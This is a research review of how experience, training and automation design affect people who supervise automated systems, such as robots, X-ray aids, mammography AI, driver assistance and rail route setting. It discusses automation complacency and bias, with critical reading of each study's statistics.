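Experienced supervisors may also be more aware of what is happening around them, whether or not a fault occurs. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, tested this with 30 men in a simulated armoured vehicle. The "skilled" participants had used the simulator at least five times, while the beginners' only experience with it was practice before the test. The skilled participants did better on every measure of awareness and performance.

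| | Beginners | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Score on freeze questions (SAGAT) | 71.5 | 79.25 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 17.43 | 23.3 |
| Correct operations | 92% | 97% |
| Shots that hit | 83% | 95% |
| Time to destroy a target | 18.7 s | 16.7 s |

Pei and colleagues' tests don't support their conclusion that experience significantly improves awareness. They found no significant difference in any of the three performance measures or any of the eye measures, and they report no test for the two awareness scores. Their statistics also fit a comparison of only six measurements, although the study had 30 participants. A comparison that small could easily miss even a large real difference, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of experience either.

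The self-ratings would probably favour skilled participants anyway, because SART includes a rating of how familiar the situation is. Skilled participants also had slightly narrower pupils and eyelid openings, which Pei and colleagues interpreted as a sign of efficiency. But the eye data are hard to use, because the reported blink frequency is about 60 per second in both groups. That is too fast for a person and looks more like the camera's frame rate.

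### Working with an automated aid

Beginners have more to gain from a machine's advice than experts do, as long as the machine is fairly good. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students who had never done the job. Each person inspected 265 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that they could switch off. It either announced a possible target or drew a red frame around it. The aid raised an alarm for every target, but it also raised some false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong item.

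Without the aid, the screeners were much better than the students at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, with a d′ of 2.29 compared with 1.15. The aid raised the students' d′ to 1.49, closing about 30% of the gap to unaided screeners, but left the screeners' d′ almost unchanged at 2.33. It also raised the share of targets marked correctly from 42% to 57% for students and from 74% to 78% for screeners. The evidence that the aid helped students more than screeners is borderline for detection (p = 0.060) and stronger for marking the right item (p = 0.009).

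The aid did change the screeners' response bias. Both groups tended to let doubtful bags through, and the aid reduced this tendency in both. The screeners' c, the measure of this bias, fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Converted into rates, their averages correspond to catching roughly 84% of the targets instead of 76%, while raising false alarms on about 9% of safe bags instead of 6%. An airport might well accept the extra false alarms in order to catch more targets. Among students, the aid also improved their ability to tell bags with targets from safe ones.

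The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did. When it signalled a target, screeners rejected the bag 76% of the time, compared with 58% for students. When it signalled none, they passed the bag 96% of the time, compared with 88%. Yet the two groups rated their trust in the aid about equally. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm decisions they had already made. But a good screener and a good aid will often agree even if the screener ignores the aid, because both are usually right. Some of the extra agreement may therefore not reflect trust in the aid or good judgement about it.

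Two features of the comparison may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The images were in grey because students wouldn't know what the usual colours meant, so screeners lost information they normally rely on. The targets were guns and knives, which have familiar shapes. Chavaillaz and colleagues acknowledge that the aid might have helped screeners more with items that are harder to recognise, such as explosives.

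### Confidence

In the tunnel study, confidence did not rise steadily with experience. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, intermediates at 4.17 and experienced participants at 6.8. Novices were therefore about as confident as experienced participants, although novices got the worst results of the three groups and experienced participants got the best. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices overestimated themselves and that intermediates knew enough to see their limits.

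These ratings come from only 19 of the 27 participants: all five experienced participants and seven from each of the other two groups. If the four novices who gave no rating were less sure than the seven who did, the true average for novices would be lower.

In the baggage study, screeners were more confident than students, as one would expect, with average ratings of 7.5 and 4.4 out of 10. The tasks probably explain some of the difference between the studies' findings. Beginners can tell when they don't recognise the overlapping grey objects in a baggage image. When a robot is against a wall, however, both the problem and the solution seem obvious to a beginner, who doesn't know that the robot often gets free or that the gap ahead will trap it again.

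If novices can't tell when the robot needs help, the robot could ask for it. Nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' participants were willing to respond to such a request, and most preferred the robot to ask. This preference was more common among novices, but the difference between groups was not significant. Requests would not have helped in the third tunnel, because a robot that doesn't detect that it has picked the wrong route won't ask for help.

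### Who becomes experienced

None of these studies randomly assigned people to gain experience, so their groups may have differed beforehand. The clearest case is the screeners, who had passed selection, training and certification to a national authority's standards. People who did badly would have had trouble getting or keeping the job. The screeners were also 46 years old on average, compared with 26 for the students, which may well have put them at a disadvantage, since visual search tends to slow with age. The benefit of experience could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in d′ suggests.

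Somebody who finds Claude Code frustrating may quit after 20 sessions and so be missing from the figures for session 750. If half of new users were relaxed about approvals and half were nervous, and the nervous ones usually quit, the share of sessions with automatic approval would rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits. Anthropic could check this by looking at how the users who eventually reach 750 sessions behaved at the beginning.

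The navigators' success at catching the compass drift differed more by education than by rank. Seven of the 11 with a degree caught it, compared with only eight of the 39 without one. Chan and colleagues assumed that the more educated candidates had more watchkeeping experience, but a degree might equally reflect general ability, better teaching or more confidence about contradicting an instrument. The published figures don't separate these explanations. The officer who reacted fastest had taken a course on navigation equipment and simulators, so training could also account for part of the apparent effect of experience.

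Researchers can deal with some of this by comparing people who do the same task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The researchers then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and the user's broad occupational group. They counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as a passed test. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

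Users who knew the task also did better in sessions where something went wrong, such as a test failing or the user getting frustrated. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also abandoned 19% of them without the agent writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Supervision matters most in these sessions, so this gives some support to the idea that knowing the task helps people intervene well.

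However, the expertise ratings may be partly circular. The model based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user has fewer chances to look confused in a session that goes well, so success could raise the rating as well as result from expertise. Testing users before they started would avoid this problem.

Being a programmer helped little by comparison. Users in software-related jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and other users did so in 29%. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert on that task without ever having written code. So an employer who chose supervisors by their years of programming would be selecting for the wrong kind of experience.

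### Pilots, controllers and gamers

The same problem comes up in choosing people to supervise drones. Pilots know what an aircraft does in the air, and air traffic controllers are used to following several aircraft on a screen. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, used a simulator to test both groups and people with a background in human factors. Some automation acted only after the operator agreed, and some acted unless the operator objected. The three groups did not differ significantly in performance, workload or awareness.

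A single study can easily miss a moderate benefit, so this result doesn't prove that flying experience is useless. Reynolds notes that earlier research on whether pilots' skills carry over to drones was rare and contradictory. At the time, the US Air Force and Navy wanted drone operators to have trained on crewed aircraft. Reynolds cites evidence that this training often caused negative transfer, meaning that habits from flying crewed aircraft interfered with operating drones. For example, a pilot may rely on feeling the aircraft move, which isn't possible from the ground.

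People who play a lot of video games are another obvious group to recruit. In a US Army study, *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people from the Orlando area each supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone, while watching the surroundings for armed people and vehicles. In each mission, they also answered five questions while the simulation was paused. The 13 who often played action games, such as shooters and racing games, answered significantly more of the questions correctly than the other 17.

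Unlike the other participants, the gamers also kept looking at the drone's video no matter how much automation they had. Wright and colleagues infer that people need practice to learn how to use that information. Earlier studies they cite linked gaming to faster reactions, better tracking of moving targets and better visual memory.

The participants were not assigned to play games, so people who are already good at following a busy screen may enjoy action games more. Wright and colleagues found no association between gaming and spatial ability, which is evidence against one version of this explanation, but with only 30 people they would have detected only a strong association. The awareness result was also only slightly below the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.042), and the study tested many possible differences.

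### Spatial ability and attention

Wright and colleagues also measured abilities that people bring to the job and that may change little with experience. One test measured spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing another way and work out where things would be. The researchers split participants into higher and lower halves by score, then gave everyone three missions with different amounts of help from a software agent called RoboLeader. In the manual mission, RoboLeader did nothing. In the semi-autonomous mission, it kept the vehicles the right distance apart, and in the fully autonomous mission, it also proposed new routes for the operator to approve.

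Overall, participants detected 55% of the targets in the manual mission, 65% in the semi-autonomous one and 64% in the fully autonomous one. Participants with lower spatial ability detected more targets with each increase in autonomy. Those with higher ability did best in the semi-autonomous mission, and with full autonomy they fell back to about the level of the lower group. Autonomy also affected the two groups' awareness differently. In the manual mission, the higher group answered 84% of the awareness questions correctly and the lower group 57%. With either level of autonomy, the lower group nearly caught up, while the higher group did not improve.

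Wright and colleagues think full autonomy may have left the more able people too little to do, so they stopped paying full attention. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The pattern also appeared with only one of their two spatial tests. The other, in which people judge whether two drawings could show the same cube from different sides, predicted neither target detection nor awareness. This may be because following a convoy on a map requires people to reorient themselves, not to rotate cubes. To show this, though, the researchers would need to predict the difference beforehand and find it again in new participants.

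Wright and colleagues also asked people to rate how well they could focus and shift their attention, which psychologists call attentional control. They conclude that people who rated themselves highly benefited from more autonomy and that the others struggled regardless. The evidence for this is mainly eye measurements. As autonomy increased, the pupils of the high-rated group shrank, which can mean less mental effort, while those of the low-rated group stayed about the same size. But the difference between the two groups' trends was not statistically significant, and the groups reported similar workloads. So the study gives little reason to choose supervisors by a questionnaire about attention.

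If the result for spatial orientation holds up, the advantage of a good supervisor depends on how much the machine does. Comparing high and low scorers would show a large difference in awareness in the manual mission but very little in the fully autonomous one. The X-ray aid also brought students closer to screeners. A gap between experienced and new supervisors may therefore shrink or disappear when a system gains automation, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

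### Following people as they gain experience

Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence about cause, since a screener's spatial ability is unlikely to change much from one year to the next. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,717 airport screeners over four years that included such comparisons. Detection improved with hours of computer-based training, with large gains up to around 50 hours and much smaller ones after that. Poor screeners may have left during those years, which would exaggerate the improvement, but selection is a less convincing explanation here than for a single comparison between screeners and students.

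That study measured hours of practice with training software, not time on the job. In training, screeners see many dangerous items and can find out which ones they missed. On an ordinary shift, they see very few and may never learn about a knife that got through, so the same number of hours at a checkpoint might teach them much less.

Other studies suggest that the biggest improvement comes early. In the coding sessions, users rated intermediate succeeded almost as often as experts. In the tunnels, intermediates did nearly as well as people with years of experience on the simulator. Only one of the 16 navigators aged 21 or under caught the compass drift, compared with about 40% in each of the older age groups, including those over 30. Age is a crude measure of experience, and the groups are small. But if supervisors learn most of their skill early, their first 50 hours of experience matter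 much more than the years between their fifth and tenth.

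## Why do trained and experienced supervisors still miss failures?

In Chan and colleagues' ship simulator study, half of the qualified officers went off course because of a faulty compass. Some may have lacked the skill to detect the fault, but researchers have long suspected that reliable machines also change how people pay attention, including people who know the job well.

Trained and experienced supervisors can still miss failures because of automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, as when a supervisor stops glancing at a robot's map. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a supervisor might see a wall on the video but accept a "path clear" message.

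### How checking falls off

Suppose Luis's tunnel robot now fails only about once every 1,000 hours. No alarm sounds when it fails, and he has two minutes to notice before the robot is damaged. He works 1,500 hours a year, so he can expect about 1.5 failures a year. If he glances at the robot once a minute, he will catch them all, but that takes 90,000 glances a year, and almost every one will show the robot working normally.

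Luis also has reports to write and a second robot to watch. If he glances at the first robot every five minutes instead, he makes 72,000 fewer glances a year, which saves him 100 hours at five seconds each. He notices the benefit every day because his other work goes better, but he doesn't notice that 60% of the two-minute failures now start and end between glances. On average, he will miss 0.9 of the year's 1.5 failures.

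Luis learns very little about this from his job. If failures happen at random, he has a 41% chance of going a year without missing one, in which case his new habit will look as safe as the old one. There is a 22% chance that the robot won't fail at all that year. If it can fail in five equally common ways, there is a 22% chance that any particular one won't occur in five years of work.

A supervisor may not learn even from the few failures he does see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when that took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

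### Twenty minutes of steady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration of complacency. In the study, 40 people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine caught some malfunctions, and participants had to catch the rest. Its reliability was constantly low or constantly high for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

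After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

The participants could recognise the failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention. This differs from the lapses of vigilance that worried Bainbridge, because participants with no other task monitored well. However, the sessions ended after about half an hour, around the point where Bainbridge expected vigilance to fail.

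Some people in the constant group had consistently unreliable automation, so complacency may not require a good record, and unchanging reliability may be enough. However, Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, not how often they checked, so the drop in checking is an inference.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded how participants checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and the aid diagnosed the system's faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, and then appeared for 10 seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so the researchers could tell whether someone had checked enough.

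In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without verifying it properly. Manzey and colleagues found that people could also make this mistake after checking. Some may have seen the contradictory readings and discounted them, while others seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Asking these people to check more often wouldn't help much.

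### What practice and training don't fix

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both affect naive and expert participants. Complacency, which they say occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor won't necessarily prevent it.

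These conclusions don't rule out a benefit from training. "Simple practice" means more of the same work, which for Luis is thousands more glances at a robot that is working properly. Training may also reduce a problem that it can't prevent. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did, which is the main argument for training with deliberate failures.

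The experiments may also exaggerate how biased working professionals are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of AI advice that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and benefited most from finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

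### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiologists reading mammograms are experts doing their own job, and the best-known study of them found a large automation bias effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists classed as very experienced averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study.

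| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no visible difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers read about twice as many images correctly as the others, but still got more than half wrong.

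These figures don't show how much harm the wrong advice did. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how each group would have scored without one, and part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later images. A real system that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust, and a more accurate one would give them fewer chances to discover its weaknesses.

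Later studies agree that experience helps, and some suggest that it helps more than Dratsch and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans both with and without a commercial AI system. The AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. At those locations, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For the three very experienced readers, the count was 19 of 30 both times. The AI still helped the inexperienced readers, whose detection of real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%.

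*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 20 radiology residents who read descriptions of invented breast cases. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45% when it was misleading. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% and 89%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback also hurt students (a 9.6% fall in accuracy) more than qualified radiographers (4.3%). A doctor who can already interpret the case can compare the AI's advice with their own judgment.

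But that only helps if the doctor forms an independent view, which may be less likely when the AI flags nothing than when it raises a false alarm. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cancer-free cases where it raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

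When an alarm marks a spot, an expert can examine it and dismiss the alarm, but without an alarm the expert has no particular spot to check. Many readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch everything, and worried little about what it might miss. However, Taib and colleagues' results could also be explained if readers simply became more reluctant to recall patients in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI displayed.

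The eye tracking suggests that the readers kept looking. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the additional cancers they missed, so some readers may have looked at a tumour without recognising it, as Manzey and colleagues' participants seem to have done with their readings. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, calls this a pilot study, and ten readers are too few to be sure.

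The main evidence against relying on experience comes from a larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays. None of the factors of years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whether AI assistance would help or harm a radiologist's performance. This doesn't directly contradict the smaller studies, which isolated the effect of wrong advice rather than measuring the overall effect of assistance. But it means that an employer can't identify the radiologists whom AI will harm from their CVs.

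### Drivers after a month

Radiologists in an experiment see a failure every few minutes. Drivers who use partial automation are in a situation much closer to Luis's. The car steers, brakes and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over.

In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, drivers used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel. At first, drivers did this about as often with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to do it with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*,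 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a follow-up study of 29 drivers in three groups, found more mixed results. Two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, at about the same rate in both halves, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different versions of the software, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that explained the difference. So attention doesn't always decline gradually, and some drivers may be distracted a lot from early on.

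Drivers in another IIHS study learned from experience how to keep attention warnings from escalating. The 14 participants, who had never used partial automation before, drove a Tesla for a month. Reuters' *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if the system trains drivers to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

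Design can also affect whether people are willing to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering. People choose their own cars, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

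These studies all measured distraction or willingness to act, not how many failures the drivers would have missed. Looking away can be fatal, as it was in the 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. But drivers may pick up their phones mainly on empty, straight roads where the car rarely needs them, and a monthly total doesn't separate phone use there from phone use in heavy traffic.

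### Justified reliance or complacency?

Experienced supervisors sometimes have good reasons to watch less. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers at work, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The signaller monitors ARS and can set a route before it does or switch it off for a stretch of track. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes.

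On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time purely monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things like chatting, reading and making tea. These shares varied widely, even between people at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic. Across all the sessions, monitoring took 16% to 73% of the time and intervening took 1% to 19%. No one left the workstation for more than three minutes at a time.

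Signallers who intervened less than their colleagues at the same workstation rated their understanding of how ARS worked and why it made its decisions more highly, and they trusted it more. The amount of monitoring had no detectable relationship with trust. Signallers who can predict the system may intervene less because they don't need to correct it as often.

The data could also mean that low interveners trusted ARS without justification. They agreed more than high interveners that they felt certain ARS would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to. Balfe and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's understanding was correct or count the ARS mistakes that signallers let through. The comparison was also small, with eight low interveners and five high ones. Across 19 statements and three kinds of activity, nine differences were significant, when chance alone would produce about three.

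Judging whether a supervisor is complacent requires knowing how much checking the system needs. That depends on how often it fails, how long a failure stays recoverable, how much harm a missed failure does and what else the supervisor could do with the time. Each year, Luis's habit of checking every five minutes saves 100 hours but adds 0.9 missed failures. His employer may accept that if a missed failure means replacing a wheel on the robot, but if it could kill a miner, a glance every minute is worth the extra time.

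Luis has too little data to make this judgement well himself. Even after a full year without seeing a failure, he can be 95% confident only that the robot fails less than once every 500 hours, and that assumes he would have noticed every failure. An employer with 100 such robots collects 150,000 hours of records in the same year, so it can estimate the failure rate far better and tell Luis how often to look.

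Total monitoring time also doesn't show when the checking happens. The signallers all said that ARS performed well under normal conditions, but they rated it poorly during disruption. A signaller who monitors little under normal conditions and closely when trains run late is relying on the system when it works well. Another could monitor for the same total time but spread it evenly, and so be complacent during disruption. Balfe and colleagues did see signallers sit up and watch actively around their interventions, though monitoring was not unusually high in the three sessions with larger problems. To distinguish the two kinds of signaller, an assessor would have to compare their checks with what each situation required, as Manzey and colleagues could with their hidden readings, or stage a failure and see whether they catch it.

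## Which kinds of training make people better supervisors?

An instructor can teach Luis by staging failures, as an assessor might to see whether he catches them. The instructor could also explain how the robot works, warn him about complacency, or have him practise taking over. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on students and novice drivers, and some work much better than others.

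### Explaining the system

People who supervise complicated machines often think their biggest problem is not knowing how the machine works. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 soldiers who operated, taught or evaluated the US Army's Patriot missile defence system. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Incomplete understanding of the system had the highest average rank, 6.9, and automation bias came seventh, at 3.0. Technical specialists ranked automation bias higher than the other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that people who know the system better see this danger more clearly, but their groups were too small to test this. They also proposed seven kinds of training but did not test them.

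Experiments with drivers give less reason to rely on explanation, at least when it's brief. In a recent Japanese simulator study, 55 people who had never used partial automation got a five-minute briefing. Twenty were told only the minimum, 15 learned how the car's cameras sense the road, and 20 learned where the system stops working well and when they would have to step in. After 15 minutes of automated driving, the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle, and the system signaled the driver to take over.

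The drivers who learned about the system's limits reacted more slowly than those who learned how it works, and neither group differed significantly from the drivers with the minimal briefing. The researchers had expected the drivers who learned about limits to react fastest. The results may be partly because the briefings focused on rain and fog, while the test involved hard braking.

Hearing about the system's limits didn't make people trust it less, either. On a scale from 0 to 100, that group's average trust rating rose from 52 to 58 right after the briefing, and to 70 after a short practice drive in which nothing went wrong. Trust rose by a similar amount in the other groups.

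The content of an explanation may matter more than the amount. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who learned about their own responsibilities took over sooner than drivers who learned about the system's limits. Learning about limits also made novices less interested in using the system.

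### Warning people about their own errors

An instructor can also describe the mistakes that supervisors tend to make. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of this on 144 students who flew a simple simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. They kept a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them which button to press. It stayed silent about six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

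The experimenter told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check everything, but the experimenter first explained automation bias and the two kinds of error it involves.

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
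| You must check, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The explanation led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions than the first group. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for training that only requires talking. But these students still made the error 43% of the time, even though they had been told exactly what it was.

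Skitka concluded that explaining the errors works but ordering people to check doesn't. The second conclusion is less certain. The reported test statistic looks too large for the averages and spreads printed beside it. In a recalculation from those figures that assumes groups of equal size, the first and third groups still differ significantly. The second group doesn't differ significantly from either, so a plain order to check may help a little.

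Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Neither this nor having a second crew member made a difference. None of the measures changed how many unannounced events people missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the warning, but when the aid gives no instruction, they have to remember it unprompted while busy with something else.

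Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't fully explain the students' problem. In another of Skitka's studies, people followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated how often it was right (about 82% of the time, against a true figure of 94%).

### Letting the aid fail during training

A supervisor who has only heard about failures may not act on that knowledge until one happens. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this in 2008 with 24 engineering students and a simulated life-support system like the one Manzey and colleagues also used. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, they trained for an hour with an aid that raised an alarm for each fault, diagnosed it and recommended a repair.

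All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of them, while for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The students recorded every fault, and the experimenter used these records to give feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody would overlook the faults the aid had missed.

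The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid worked properly for the first nine, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. Excluding one student who had broken the rules left 23.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

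The two groups differed greatly at the first missed fault, although the percentages correspond to only about eight of ten people and two of eleven. Both groups had heard the same warning, so the gap came from having experienced the failure and having had somebody point it out. By the second missed fault, the group with only the warning had nearly caught up, but they had learned the lesson during the test, and in a mine that first missed fault could have destroyed a robot.

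The training didn't help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them followed, split almost evenly between the groups. By then everyone had had the chance to notice that the aid missed faults, so this result isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of training. But the groups had also checked diagnoses equally little earlier in the test, when the aid was working properly. On average they opened 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

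More thorough checking seems to help. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But encountering missed faults in training didn't teach students to check diagnoses.

The Berlin laboratory had already run the reverse experiment, also with 24 people. Half saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that it could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still imperfectly. But they looked at the system no more often than the others while the aid reported no faults.

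These experiments suggest that people learn from a failure that the aid can fail in that particular way, such as by missing an alarm or giving a wrong diagnosis, rather than that it is unreliable in general. This is reasonable, since a machine can be good at one job and bad at another, but it means that an instructor has to stage each kind of failure. If Luis's robot can fail in five ways and his course includes only jams, he may learn little about the other four.

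### One early failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, studied how much experiencing a single automation failure affects the way people handle a later failure of the same kind. They trained 88 engineering students on the life-support system and admitted to the experiment only those who could pass a test of handling faults by hand. They told all the participants that the aid was good but imperfect and that they should always check it. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Anyone who accepted it would have quickly discovered the mistake, because the alarm stayed red until they chose the right repair.

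The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it was wrong again. Of the 44 people without an earlier failure, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one (5%). Because so few people made this mistake, the true gap could be from about 3 to 29 percentage points.

In the groups that worked for two hours, people who had experienced a failure of the aid opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. The gap lasted the whole session. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and partly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but people's checking didn't decline as their trust returned.

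Reichenbach and colleagues' participants followed wrong advice far less often than Bahner and colleagues' did, even without an earlier failure. They had to pass a test of manual fault-finding, which may have helped, because someone who can diagnose a fault unaided is more likely to notice when the aid is wrong. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including how much of the repair the aid carried out.

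### A week later

In one experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process and came back a week later for a three-hour test. Some had trained with an aid that always worked, some with one that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and some with one that failed to detect faults. In the test, the aid failed in both ways for everyone.

People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had presumably learned that the aid sometimes misses faults but is right when it gives a diagnosis. So training can still affect people after a week, but the effect isn't always helpful. The groups also began the test with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared as the test went on.

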